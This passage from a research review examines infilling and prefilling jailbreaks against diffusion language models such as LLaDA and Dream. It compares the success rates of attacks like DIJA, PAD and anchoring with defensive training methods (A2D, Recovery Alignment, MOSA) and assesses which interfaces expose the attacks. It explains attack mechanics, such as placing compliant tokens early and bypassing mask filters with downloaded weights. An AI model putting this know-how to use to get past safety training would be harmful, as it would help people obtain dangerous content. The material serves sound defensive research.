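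| MMaDA, reward training from blank responses | 2.0% | 6.3% | 25.3% | 49.3% | 80.7% | 94.7% |

When sixteen tokens of a harmful answer, an eighth of the response, are already in place, LLaDA's safety training makes little difference. The attack's success rate on LLaDA is within ten percentage points of its rate on MMaDA, which has had no safety training. Supervised safety training, the method closest to plain refusal training, made no real difference no matter how many tokens were in place.

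The two MMaDA rows are the best test of the third premise. In reward training, the model writes complete responses, a separate model scores them for safety and usefulness, and training favours those with high scores. Yamabe and Sakuma ran a version in which every response started blank. It cut the model's compliance with plain requests from four in five to one in fifty. With sixteen compliant tokens in place, the same training lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.3% to 80.7%, and DIJA's from 97.3% to 88.0%. Training that makes compliance rare from a blank response can therefore leave it common from a partly compliant one.

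But the MMaDA rows also count against a strict version of the argument. With one compliant token, the rate fell from 90.0% to 6.3%, even though this training never started from such a state. The effect of training on blank responses evidently carries over to nearly blank ones, then fades as more compliant words appear. The toy calculation shows the same pattern. Lowering compliance from a blank response also lowers it given a fragment, but strong enough evidence from the fragment can outweigh this improvement.

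The judge reads the inserted words along with the rest of the response, which is a weakness of the test. At 32 tokens, a quarter of the response comes from the harmful answer, and Yamabe and Sakuma consider a safe response almost impossible there. This problem affects the figures for one and four tokens much less.

Inserting tokens can also nearly eliminate common refusal phrases without making most responses harmful. Yamabe and Sakuma added up the probability of these phrases and found that four inserted tokens brought the total close to zero, yet GPT-4o judged only 44% of LLaDA's responses with four inserted tokens harmful. The rest must have been safe for another reason. Perhaps they refused in unusual words, gave a harmless answer, or were too muddled to count as harmful.

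### Is parallel decoding a cause?

Wen and colleagues attribute the weakness to diffusion models reading text on both sides of a gap and decoding many tokens in parallel.

The anchoring test suggests that parallel decoding is not the cause of the vulnerability. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, LLaDA keeps one new token per step, so it has as many chances to switch to a refusal as an autoregressive model. A single compliant token still raised the attack success rate from 2% to about 20%. PAD supports the same conclusion, since halving the number of tokens kept per step made it more successful.

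Keeping one token per step does not remove all parallelism, because the network still predicts every blank at each step and the selection rule can choose any of them. Jeung and colleagues removed that choice by making LLaDA fill the blanks from left to right. DIJA then succeeded on 81.3% of requests, compared with 83.1% under the usual confidence rule. In that setting, the main remaining difference from an autoregressive model is that the network's predictions can use the fixed text after each blank.

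The other half of the evidence comes from autoregressive models. Lyu and colleagues started a model on a refusal, inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in it, and let the model continue. The phrase could turn the response harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. These models write one token at a time and read only the text before it, so this kind of failure requires neither parallel decoding nor two-sided reading. Both kinds of model seem to have learned to begin and continue a refusal, but not to return to one after compliant text. Two-sided reading still matters because it lets fixed text influence the blanks before it as well as those after it.

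Parallel decoding can also produce inconsistent text. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains that a masked diffusion model can get the probabilities right at each position and still miss the constraints that link positions, and that later steps then have to build on any inconsistent choice. In a response to a harmful request, this could put a word from a refusal next to a word from an answer. That might help or hinder an attacker, depending on which word influences later steps more.

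The best case for a harmful effect comes from Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*. They found that when LLaDA processed disguised requests, words such as "sorry" and words such as "Here" both had high probability in a late layer, in different positions. They argue that the usual rule, which keeps the most confident predictions, tends to discard the refusal words. When they chose the positions to keep at random instead, disguised requests succeeded about ten percentage points less often, but the text became less fluent.

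This concerns which predictions the software keeps, not how many it keeps at once, and it applies to requests that start from a blank response. Under DIJA, where fixed text is in place from the start, which predictions it keeps matters less. Keeping predictions in random order lowered the success rate by about six points on LLaDA and one on Dream, and raised it slightly on LLaDA-1.5. The fixed text has probably already tilted the predictions by the time the rule is applied to select between refusal and compliance.

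### Energy landscapes and early commitment

Two accounts from 2026 describe the failure in other terms. Bach and colleagues picture generation as movement across a landscape with a safe basin and a harmful basin, separated by a barrier. They define a safety gap for any partly filled response $z$:

$$\Delta E(z, q) = \log \frac{P(\text{the finished response is safe} \mid q, z)}{P(\text{the finished response is harmful} \mid q, z)}$$

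A response is in the safe basin when the gap is positive and in the harmful basin when it is negative. On this account, safety training makes the gap large and positive for a harmful request with a blank response. A jailbreak either disguises this starting point or later pushes the response across the barrier between the basins.

The toy calculation illustrates this. From a blank response, the chatbot's odds of refusing are 99 to 1, which gives a gap of 4.6. The fragment lowers the gap by the logarithm of 5,000, or 8.5, to −3.9. The energy account and the coverage argument therefore agree that training raised the gap at one starting point and the attacker chose another. The landscape alone does not explain why training left the gap low elsewhere. That explanation also depends on the fact that refusal examples contain no compliant words.

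Computing the full gap takes too much computation, so Bach and colleagues approximate it by comparing refusal words with compliance words at each blank and summing the results. One strongly compliant position can in principle outweigh all the others in this sum, which is consistent with the large effect of inserting a single token. They also prove that moving the gap from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ requires a minimum change in the model's predictions, and that this minimum grows with $\delta^2$. They expect this change to reveal an attack.

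The second result assumes that the response starts on the safe side, which may not be true for the attacks that matter most here. Under DIJA, the model usually leaned further towards compliance at the first step than for harmless requests, so many of these responses probably start in the harmful basin and have no barrier to cross. The account is more useful for measuring and detecting attacks than for explaining infilling.

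Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to timing. They found that in LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the response. They call this weakness shallow-step alignment, meaning that the tokens the model keeps in the earliest steps largely determine whether the response is safe.

To test this, they fixed one short phrase, either compliant or a refusal, at different positions in a 128-token response before generation began. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to StrongREJECT requests.

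| Model and phrase | No phrase | Phrase at 1% of the response | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, compliant phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, compliant phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Base LLaDA, refusal phrase | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Base Dream, refusal phrase | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

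Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens set early in generation matter wherever they appear in the response. This holds for LLaDA, where even a phrase three quarters of the way through raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.3% to 29.7%. But the conclusion is too broad for Dream, where a phrase in the second half of the response had almost no effect. The test also varied only the phrase's position, not its timing, because every phrase was in place before the first generation step.

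This comparison isolates the effect of position better than any of those between prefilling and infilling, because the words and the response length stay the same. An attacker who can fix only one short phrase does best to put it at the start. One generic phrase in the middle achieves so little that DIJA's high success on Dream must depend on having several fixed phrases or on their content. This is consistent with the coverage argument, because a phrase late in the response leaves the opening free for a short refusal. A short refusal followed by other text is closer to the training examples than a refusal between compliant phrases.

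Other experiments did vary the timing of the refusal word. Li and colleagues forced "Sorry" into the first position at different points in a 64-step process while LLaDA was answering disguised requests. Forcing it in earlier prevented more unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues kept a refusal word at a chosen step if it was already the top prediction at some position. On the base models, this helped in the first few steps and did almost nothing after step 8.

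However, the effects of timing and content are hard to separate here. By step 32, a response that is turning harmful contains many compliant words that one "Sorry" has to outweigh, while at step 1 it contains none. This difference would make early steps matter most even if the step number had no effect of its own. Yamabe and Sakuma's results support this reading, since later interventions did more damage in their test because they left more compliant words in place. If early steps were decisive in themselves, later interventions should have done less damage.

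Another of Wang and colleagues' findings is harder to reconcile with the coverage argument. They traced the predictions behind safe and unsafe answers and found signs of refusal in nearly all of both. Among LLaDA's unsafe answers, 98% showed a refusal signal at some point, but the model kept a refusal word in only 4.1%, compared with 98% of its safe answers. The signal also lasted about 21 steps on average in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones. Dream showed the same pattern. If refusal training had taught the models nothing about partly compliant responses, the unsafe answers should have shown fewer of these signals.

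This count depends on how strong a prediction must be to qualify as a signal, and many of the signals may come from the first steps, before much compliant text is in place. Still, it agrees with the MMaDA results, where training from blank responses carried over to responses with a few compliant words. Refusal training seems to leave a weak tendency to refuse in states it never covered, but this tendency is usually lost during ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues could lower attack success rates without retraining by having the software keep refusal words that persist through the early steps.

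Researchers could settle most of this by testing the effect of content separately from that of timing. They could stop generation at the same step, with the same number of tokens in the same positions, and vary only whether those tokens came from a refusal, a harmless text or a compliant answer. If the coverage argument is right, only the compliant tokens should sharply raise the rate of harmful answers. The harmless text should also raise it if the step itself matters.

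## Training that teaches refusal from partly filled responses

Refusal training may fail against infilling because its examples contain no compliant text. If so, adding such text should help much more than training refusals into other positions or training longer from blank responses. Four training methods test this prediction.

Wen and colleagues pair DIJA's partly filled responses with refusals. In A2D, Jeung and colleagues mask harmful answers and train the model to end the text in every gap. Yamabe and Sakuma's Recovery Alignment has the model continue from a few words of a harmful answer and rewards it if the result is safe. By contrast, middle-token safety alignment (MOSA), from Xie, Song and Luo's *Where to Start Alignment?* (2026), trains the model to produce refusals in the middle of the response without showing it any compliant text.

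| Method | Response text the model sees in training | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | DIJA's fixed phrases and masks | A standard refusal |
| A2D | Random parts of a harmful answer | An end-of-text token in every gap |
| Recovery Alignment | Scattered words of a harmful answer | Any completion that scores well for safety and usefulness |
| MOSA | Masks only | A refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens |

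### Pairing the attack with a refusal

Wen and colleagues took about 10,000 harmful requests from two public safety datasets and ran them through DIJA to get a partly filled response for each. They then fine-tuned LLaDA to meet each one with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", applying the usual loss to the refusal's masked tokens. DIJA became much less successful:

| Benchmark and measure | Before | After |
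|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, evaluator rate | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| HarmBench, keyword rate | 96.3% | 33.8% |
| JailbreakBench, evaluator rate | 81.0% | 25.0% |
| JailbreakBench, keyword rate | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT score | 60.8 | 29.4 |

The effect is in the direction expected from the coverage argument, but its size is a little disappointing. Even after the model had trained on DIJA's output, DIJA succeeded on HarmBench nearly twice as often as plain requests had before the training (17.7%).

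One possible reason is where the refusal goes. In one passage Wen and colleagues describe putting it in place of the harmful content in the masked sections. In another they append it after the partly filled response and mask only the refusal. With the bakery's recipe, the appended version would be "The cake starts with ____. The baker then adds ____. I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A model that trains on this learns to refuse after the gaps, but not what to put in them. The JailbreakBench figures fit this reading. The evaluator counted 25% of outputs as harmful, yet only 19% lacked a refusal phrase, so at least six outputs in a hundred contained such a phrase and were harmful anyway. (Some may just have included a legal warning, since the list of phrases includes "illegal".)

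Wen and colleagues also did not train a control model on the same 10,000 requests with refusals but no fixed phrases, so some of the improvement could come from extra refusal training of any kind.

### Ending the text in every gap

A2D trains the model on harmful answers, which refusal training leaves out. Jeung and colleagues took harmful requests with harmful answers from BeaverTails, masked each answer at a random rate, and trained the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. They also included safe answers to both harmless and harmful requests, and trained the model to restore the original words in these.

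Suppose the bakery's chatbot must keep the cake recipe secret but may share a recipe for bread. A2D would then train on examples like these:

| Request | Masked response | Targets for the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cake recipe | Beat the ____ with the sugar, then fold in the ____ and bake for forty minutes. | end-of-text, end-of-text |
| Secret cake recipe | I'm ____, but I can't share ____ recipe. | sorry, that |
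| Bread recipe | Mix the ____ with the water, then knead the ____ and bake for forty minutes. | flour, dough |

The cake and bread instructions have the same form, so the model has to use the request and the visible words. It can't succeed by ending the text whenever it finds gaps in a set of instructions. In a harmful answer, every masked position has the same target, even where the missing word is a harmless one like "the".

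The loss is the standard one with a different target:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,r_t^i = M}\log p_\theta(y^i \mid q, r_t)\right], \qquad y^i = \begin{cases} e & \text{if the answer is harmful} \\ r_0^i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_0$ is the complete answer, $r_t$ is its masked copy, $y^i$ is the target at position $i$, and $e$ is the end-of-text token. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the masking rate $t$ varies, so the masked harmful answers range from almost complete to almost blank.

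A model minimizes this loss by predicting each target as often as it occurs in training for a given context $x$, meaning the request and the visible words. Let $h$ be the share of training texts with that context whose answers are harmful, and $g(w)$ the probability of the word $w$ in the rest. Then

$$p_\theta(e \mid x) \approx h, \qquad p_\theta(w \mid x) \approx (1 - h)\,g(w)$$

Jeung and colleagues give the same approximation and interpret $h$ as the output of a harm classifier inside the model. For example, $h$ might be 0.95 for "Beat the ____ with the sugar" after a request for the secret recipe. If "butter" would otherwise have a probability of 0.80, its probability falls to (1 − 0.95) × 0.80 = 0.04.

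A2D reverses the effect of compliant text. In the earlier toy calculation, a compliant fragment made a refusal less likely because such fragments are rare in refusals. After A2D, the same fragment next to a harmful request makes the end-of-text token more likely, because that combination of fragment and request occurs only in the harmful examples.

To see whether this works better than ordinary methods, Jeung and colleagues gave the released models other kinds of extra training and attacked them all with the same 160 HarmBench requests:

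| Extra training | LLaDA, prefilling | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, prefilling | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Safe, helpful answers only | 56.9% | 78.8% | 63.1% | 89.4% |
| Refusals | 65.8% | 79.6% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Preferences | 9.0% | 45.0% | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| A2D | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More refusal training barely changed the success rate of DIJA, which has the model fill gaps between fixed phrases, while A2D cut it to 1.3% on LLaDA and zero on Dream. The Dream results are more informative because refusal training nearly halved the success rate of prefilling there but didn't help against DIJA.

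Preference optimization, which also shows the model partly masked harmful answers, falls in between. Training on safe, helpful answers used the same dataset, BeaverTails, and barely affected DIJA, so more fine-tuning on that dataset is evidently not enough by itself.

On StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, DIJA succeeded at most 1.3% of the time against any of the three models trained with A2D. Changing the order in which the models filled the blanks never raised DIJA's success rate on HarmBench above 3.8%. It is unclear how much data the training used, because Jeung and colleagues report 30,000 examples in the main text but list 3,021 examples, 1,733 of them harmful, in an appendix.

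A2D changes both the target and the visible words, so this comparison can't separate their effects, though a further test helps a little. In separate runs, Jeung and colleagues replaced the end-of-text token with a symbol the model had never seen, the common word "the", and the rarer word "claim". DIJA's success rates were 3.1%, 3.1% and 1.9% respectively, compared with 1.3% for the end-of-text token. "Claim" is not a refusal, so the defence does not depend on a target that means "no". Training the model to write almost anything other than the missing words seems to be enough.

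The choice of token matters more for ability. The model scored 63.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the end-of-text token, but only 55.7 with "the" and 55.3 with "claim". LLaDA already writes long runs of end-of-text tokens as padding, which is probably why learning to write more of them does little damage.

The attack that leaves only one sentence of a harmful answer blank also never succeeded on Dream after A2D training. At low masking rates, A2D trains on answers almost as complete as the attack's, but their gaps are scattered, so the model had to generalize to one long gap. In a published example, the trained model fills the blank with end-of-text tokens, but the attacker's sentences stay in place around it because A2D cannot remove them.

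Jeung and colleagues also tried a version of this training on two autoregressive models, teaching them to end the text right after a harmful opening. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 47.5% to zero on Qwen2.5 and from 46.3% to zero on Llama 3.1. Results were mixed against attacks that disguise the request, and PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 barely changed (11.9% before, 11.3% after). The method can therefore work on autoregressive models too, but it is most reliable against the kind of partial response included in the training.

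### Rewarding recovery

Recovery Alignment provides a cleaner test of the coverage argument, because Yamabe and Sakuma also trained a version that differs only in the starting state. Training takes a harmful request $q$ with a harmful answer $a$, keeps about $k$ tokens of the answer at random positions, and masks the rest. The model completes the response from there, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. The objective is

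$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim m_k(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q,\, z)}\big[\,R(q, r)\,\big]$$

where $m_k(a)$ produces the partly filled response $z$, $r$ is the finished response, and $R$ is its score. For each update the procedure compares a group of six completions and reinforces those that score above the group's average. No one has to write the refusals, which is an advantage here, since a good refusal would have to fit around whatever words happen to remain.

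The number of tokens $k$ rises steadily over the 2,500 training steps, so the model is trained on easy states first. If $k$ ranged from 0 to 64, it would be 32 at the halfway point. Choosing $k$ at random worked less well, and holding it at its maximum throughout failed. When Yamabe and Sakuma set the maximum too high, the model began to earn the reward by producing meaningless text.

The control is the reward training from blank responses described earlier, in which $k$ is always zero. The table shows success rates on JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA, judged by GPT-4o. The first three columns of figures are for the anchoring attack, which leaves tokens of a harmful answer in a 128-token response.

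| Training | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | PAD | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 44.0% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 92.0% |
| MOSA | 24.0% | 79.7% | 94.7% | 32.3% | 86.7% |
| Reward training from blank responses | 22.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% | 40.7% | 82.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 1.3% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 1.0% | 35.7% |

With 16 compliant tokens in place, the control gave harmful answers 76.7% of the time, while the model trained with Recovery Alignment did so 8.3% of the time. Both were trained with the same reward model, data and algorithm, so the difference must come from the starting states. This is the best evidence for the coverage argument, even though A2D's effect was larger.

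The anchoring test creates its partly filled responses the same way the training does, so some of this success is expected. PAD and DIJA are harder tests because their fixed text does not come from a harmful answer. Recovery Alignment nearly eliminated PAD but left DIJA at 35.7%, perhaps because DIJA's full phrases are too unlike the scattered words in training. DIJA also fixes more text than PAD, and the anchoring results show that the amount matters, since 32 fixed tokens still defeated the defence half the time.

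DIJA's measured success rate after Recovery Alignment depends on the judge. It was 11.7% with Llama Guard 3 and 19.3% with keyword matching. The corresponding rates for the control were 71.3% and 70.0%, so DIJA succeeded far less often after Recovery Alignment under both judges.

Recovery Alignment was much less effective on MMaDA, which had no prior safety training. DIJA still succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the control. MMaDA had to learn both to refuse and to recover in the same 2,500 steps. Its average reward rose during training, while the rewards of the LLaDA models stayed roughly flat, so longer training might help.

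Recovery Alignment also improved LLaDA's resistance to attacks that use no fixed text. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.3% to 10.0%, and that of Crescendo, which approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns of conversation, fell from 81.3% to 45.0%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful response has to pass through states that contain harmful words, whatever the prompt, and that the trained model can still refuse at that point. ReNeLLM still succeeded 72.3% of the time, perhaps because its disguised prompts lead to responses with fewer recognizably harmful words.

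A2D did far better than Recovery Alignment against DIJA on the same benchmark and model, at 1.3% compared with 35.7%. The studies used different judges and helper models, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The training targets may explain more of it. A2D trains the model to output an end-of-text token, which can go in any gap, however much text surrounds it. Recovery Alignment trains the model to produce a complete response that is safe and reasonably useful, which gets harder with every word the attacker fixes.

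### Refusals in the middle of the response

MOSA changes where the model learns to refuse without showing it any compliant text. Xie and colleagues wrote one set of safe phrases, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", and one set of harmful continuations. During training they compare how likely the model is to write a phrase of each kind somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. If $\ell_i(w)$ is the log-probability of the word $w$ at position $i$, the score of a phrase $s$ of length $n$ is

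$$S(s) = \max_{k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_{k+j-1}(s_j)$$

with $k$ ranging over the starting positions in that window. The reward is the safe phrase's score minus the harmful phrase's score, less a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original predictions. Each safe phrase includes a token that ends the response, so even if an attacker controls the opening, the harmful part should be short.

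The method is based on the claims that the middle of a response matters more for safety than its opening, and that attackers can hardly reach the middle. To test the first claim, Xie and colleagues used 100 requests from AdvBench and fixed a phrase at the start of LLaDA's response or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. Attacks succeeded more often when the phrase was placed later. The model often returned quickly to a refusal when the phrase was at the start, but when it was in the middle, the model might begin by refusing and then go back to answering.

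Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with a compliant phrase working best at the start and losing much of its effect further on. They used the same phrase at every position, whereas Xie and colleagues used agreeable phrases at the start and procedural ones such as "The next step is" in the middle. The change in wording may therefore explain why Xie and colleagues had more success in the middle. Both teams found that LLaDA can refuse at first and then comply after fixed text in the middle, and Wang and colleagues include an example.

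For the second claim, Xie and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only send prompts. They used GCG to search for prompts that would make LLaDA write a chosen phrase at a chosen position. The search succeeded 33% of the time for the first token and 2% for the thirtieth. Asking the model in plain words to place a phrase in the middle did not work. They attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to fill responses roughly from left to right.

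That is reasonable evidence about prompts, but infilling places text in the response. An attacker who can set text there can write the middle directly, as Xie and colleagues did in the experiment that motivates MOSA, although MOSA's threat model rules out this access.

MOSA did well against prompt-based attacks. Xie and colleagues tested eight of them on AdvBench requests and scored the results with their own judge. The attacks succeeded 65.2% to 79.5% of the time on the released LLaDA and 3.8% to 14.3% of the time after MOSA. When the same training was aimed at the opening tokens, the rates were 22.4% to 36.4%. When they redirected three of the attacks towards the middle of the response, success stayed at about 5% or below, but these attacks also worked only through the prompt.

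Yamabe and Sakuma object that MOSA still trains the model from fully masked responses, so the model never learns what to do when the response already contains compliant words. Their results support this objection. MOSA roughly halved PAD's success rate but lowered DIJA's only from 92.0% to 86.7%, a slightly smaller drop than reward training from fully masked responses produced. Training a model to refuse at a new position seems to do little when the attacker has already filled in some of the text around it.

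Yamabe and Sakuma trained MOSA on a different dataset from the original, and their version may have been weaker, since it cut PAIR's success rate only from 44.3% to 27.3%. They also had a competing method to promote. But a stronger version would still train on blank responses, so the coverage argument gives no reason to expect it to stop DIJA.

### Tests by other groups

Apart from that test of MOSA, there is little independent evidence on these methods. Singh retrained LLaDA with A2D's official code and found that a later attack on the decoding process succeeded more often on the retrained model than on the released one. A2D's near-zero attack success rates therefore apply to attacks that fix text before generation, but not to every way of interfering with a response.

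Jeung and colleagues tried to defeat their own end-of-text signal by adding instructions to ReNeLLM's prompts, asking for a very long answer or telling the model not to stop. On LLaDA, the attack's success rate fell from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5%. These tests changed only the prompt, so they provide little evidence of how well the signal works against an attacker who controls the software.

Other researchers have tried to protect models during decoding, without retraining them. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) evaluates several such defences on LLaDA and Dream with 100 HarmBench requests. Its own method, which uses examples of unsafe responses to guide the denoising steps, left DIJA's success rate close to its rate on the unprotected models, and Llama Guard flagged about four fifths of the responses as unsafe. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*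 (2026) reports better results from steering the model and re-masking unsafe text. On JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA, the average success rate of several attacks, including DIJA, fell from 41.4% to 22.7%.

The averages and benchmarks differ too much to rank the results, but neither result is close to A2D's. This fits the view that the model has not learned how to respond to partly compliant text. A decoding rule can favour a refusal to which the model already assigns a high probability, but it is less effective when the fixed text has made refusals improbable.

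### Ability and computing cost

None of the four methods did much damage to LLaDA's general ability:

| Method | General knowledge, before → after | Programming, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 65.7 → 64.2 | 31.7 → 29.8 |
| A2D | 66.6 → 66.2 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| Recovery Alignment | 64.0 → 63.9 | 22.0 → 17.1 |
| MOSA | 66.4 → 65.9 | 32.8 → 30.4 |

The A2D figures are averages over several tests, and the others are scores on MMLU and HumanEval, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Recovery Alignment's drop in programming is about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose slightly, from 52.2 to 52.6. The largest loss Wen and colleagues report is on GPQA, where the score fell from 32.4 to 27.5. They did not mix in ordinary training data to preserve the model's abilities, so some of that loss is probably avoidable.

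A2D needs the same amount of computation per training step as refusal training and about a third as much as preference optimization. Xie and colleagues trained MOSA in 12 minutes on two graphics processors. Recovery Alignment needs the most computation, about 16 hours on four faster processors, because the model has to generate several complete responses for every update.

### Harmless requests and sensitive editing

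A model that ends the text at every gap would be safe but useless for infilling. Yamabe and Sakuma saw a mild form of this problem when they trained only on harmful requests with harmful answers, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They fixed it by including harmless pairs from the same dataset. A2D's safe answers serve the same purpose. Wen and colleagues included no such examples, so every partly filled response in their training data led to a refusal. Their model may have learned to refuse any partly filled response, including an ordinary form or template.

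Jeung and colleagues tested for excessive refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The models trained with A2D answered all of them, while refusal training and preference optimization both made the models refuse more. They also used the 70 longest harmless requests from a similar benchmark, OR-Bench. The number that each model answered was:

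| Extra training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 10 |
| Refusals | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| Preferences | 31 | 14 | 9 |
| A2D | 33 | 38 | 9 |

After A2D training, LLaDA answered six fewer of the 70 requests and LLaDA-1.5 answered six more, differences that could easily be chance. After refusal training, LLaDA answered 21 fewer. On this evidence, A2D, the method that works against infilling, also interferes less with ordinary use than refusal training does. Dream refused most of these requests before any extra training.

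The end-of-text signal can also save time. If its probability at the first blank is high enough in the first step, the software can reject the request at once. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of the XSTest requests. A threshold of 0.8 made rejection 19.3 times faster but caused somewhat more wrong refusals.

But all of these tests start from a blank response, as does the XSTest refusal measurement in *The Tokens Strike Back*, which uses 250 unmodified harmless requests. The training changes how models handle partly filled responses, so new mistakes are most likely there. A better test would give the models harmless requests with DIJA-style phrases and gaps, and count how often they finish the text. A2D should do reasonably well, since its safe examples include masked answers of every kind.

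Legitimate editing of sensitive text is harder to handle. A nurse might ask a model to complete a half-written leaflet about overdoses, or a historian might want to restore missing words in a violent wartime order. In both cases, the visible text could look much like A2D's harmful examples. If the model fills the gap with end-of-text tokens, the user gets an unfinished document with no explanation and may think the software failed. A refusal in words would at least explain why the document is unfinished.

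Better examples could teach the model to handle many such cases when the request or the surrounding text reveals the purpose, but sometimes neither does. For example, the baker who owns the secret recipe might ask the chatbot to restore a smudged line on her recipe card, and a rival might submit the same card with the same gap. The model would receive identical text from both, so no amount of training on text could teach it to help one and refuse the other.

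## Who is able to place masks and fixed text

A company that hosts a model can tell users apart by their accounts, even if they submit the same input. It can also decide whether users may put words into the model's response. An infilling jailbreak requires that ability, so the danger depends partly on who runs the software and what input it accepts.

### Three levels of access

| Access | What the user controls | Attacks it permits |
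|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The model and all the software around it | Infilling, prefilling, tampering between steps, retraining, prompts |
| Interface that accepts gaps | The request, some fixed text and the position of the gaps | Infilling within the interface's limits, prompts |
| Chat box | The prompt | Prompts |

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can start the response in any state, change it between steps and replace the selection rule. Yamabe and Sakuma call an attacker who intervenes in the denoising process "hypothetical" and treat one who can only change the prompt as more realistic. That assumption is sensible for a hosted model but doesn't fit LLaDA, which anyone can download. They intervened in the denoising process themselves when they ran their anchoring attack.

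A person with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, so infilling adds little to what a determined attacker could already do. But infilling takes much less effort, because DIJA needs no training and stock phrases work almost as well as tailored ones.

When an interface accepts gaps, the user submits a partly filled response and the provider's software fills in the rest. This is enough for DIJA, PAD and the attack by Gan and colleagues, as long as the interface accepts several gaps alongside an ordinary request. The user cannot use anchoring or re-mask a refusal the model has begun to write, because the provider controls every step after submission.

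In a chat box, the user writes only the prompt, and the software starts the response as all masks. If the interface allows prefilling, the user can also fix text in the response, but only its opening words.

### Filtering masks from user input

A language model receives text as numbers, one for each token, and the mask has its own number. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into these numbers, may convert a particular string of characters into the mask's number. If a service allowed this in customers' messages, a customer could type masks into an ordinary chat box, and the model would fill them like any others.

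A hosted service can stop customers from placing masks by encoding their text so that it never produces a mask token, or by rejecting messages that contain one. The filter rarely affects ordinary users, because hardly anyone types the mask string by accident. It doesn't protect downloaded weights, because it is part of the software around the model, and anyone running that software can delete the filter or skip the tokenizer and enter token IDs directly.

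Some diffusion models have no masks to filter. SGLang, an open-source project for running language models on servers, describes DiffusionGemma as working "with no mask token". The host of such a model has to prevent customers from setting tokens in the response, whatever the unfilled positions contain. SGLang's server for DiffusionGemma gives customers little control over these tokens and rejects, for example, requests that impose a grammar or an output format. The company running the server could still change the code.

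### What commercial services accept

According to Inception's *Models, Endpoints, and Pricing* as of August 26, 2026, the company sold infilling in its code model, Mercury Edit 2, but not in its chat model, Mercury 2. Mercury Edit 2 also had editing but no chat. Product Hunt's *Mercury* dates the launch of Mercury Edit 2 to April 4, 2026.

| Model | Date of the information | What a user can submit |
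|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | August 26, 2026 | Chat messages |
| Mercury Edit 2, editing | August 26, 2026 | A code file with a region marked for rewriting |
| Mercury Edit 2, infilling | November 10, 2026 | The code before and after one gap |
| Mercury 3 | November 25, 2026 | Chat messages |
| DiffusionGemma | June 10, 2026 | Anything, since the weights are open |

A programmer using the infilling service sends the code before and after the cursor, and Mercury Edit 2 returns what belongs between them. Inception advises customers to put any extra context, such as a short description of the intended code, in the text before the gap. The request format in Inception's *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion* has no field for masks or a second gap. Unlike prefilling, it accepts text after the gap. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, a single gap was less effective than several but still succeeded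 on nearly a third of requests to LLaDA. That does not establish a risk for Mercury Edit 2, a different model whose safety training is unknown, and Inception may process the surrounding code differently.

The editing service gives customers less control over the output. According to Inception's *Next Edit*, the customer marks a region of a file and the model returns a new version of that region. The old words are only input, so the model can change all of them.

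Inception has moved away from infilling in its newer models. When it announced Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026, it advertised an interface compatible with OpenAI's and did not mention infilling. On November 25, Inception's *Build high-performance AI apps with Mercury* listed Mercury 3, a voice model, and a decision model, but no editing model. Most existing customers lost access to Mercury 2 and 2.5 on November 15. The page gives no closing date for Mercury Edit 2, so it may still be available to existing customers.

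Less is public about the other closed models. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, from August 2026, describes Gemini Diffusion as having a proprietary interface but does not specify what input it accepts. The report mentions ByteDance's Seed Diffusion only as one of several recent text diffusion models. It is therefore unclear whether customers of either model could supply fixed text in late 2026.

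Google has been much more open with DiffusionGemma, which it announced on June 10, 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). The weights carry an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. A company that offers DiffusionGemma to customers can restrict their access, but customers can avoid the restriction by downloading the model themselves.

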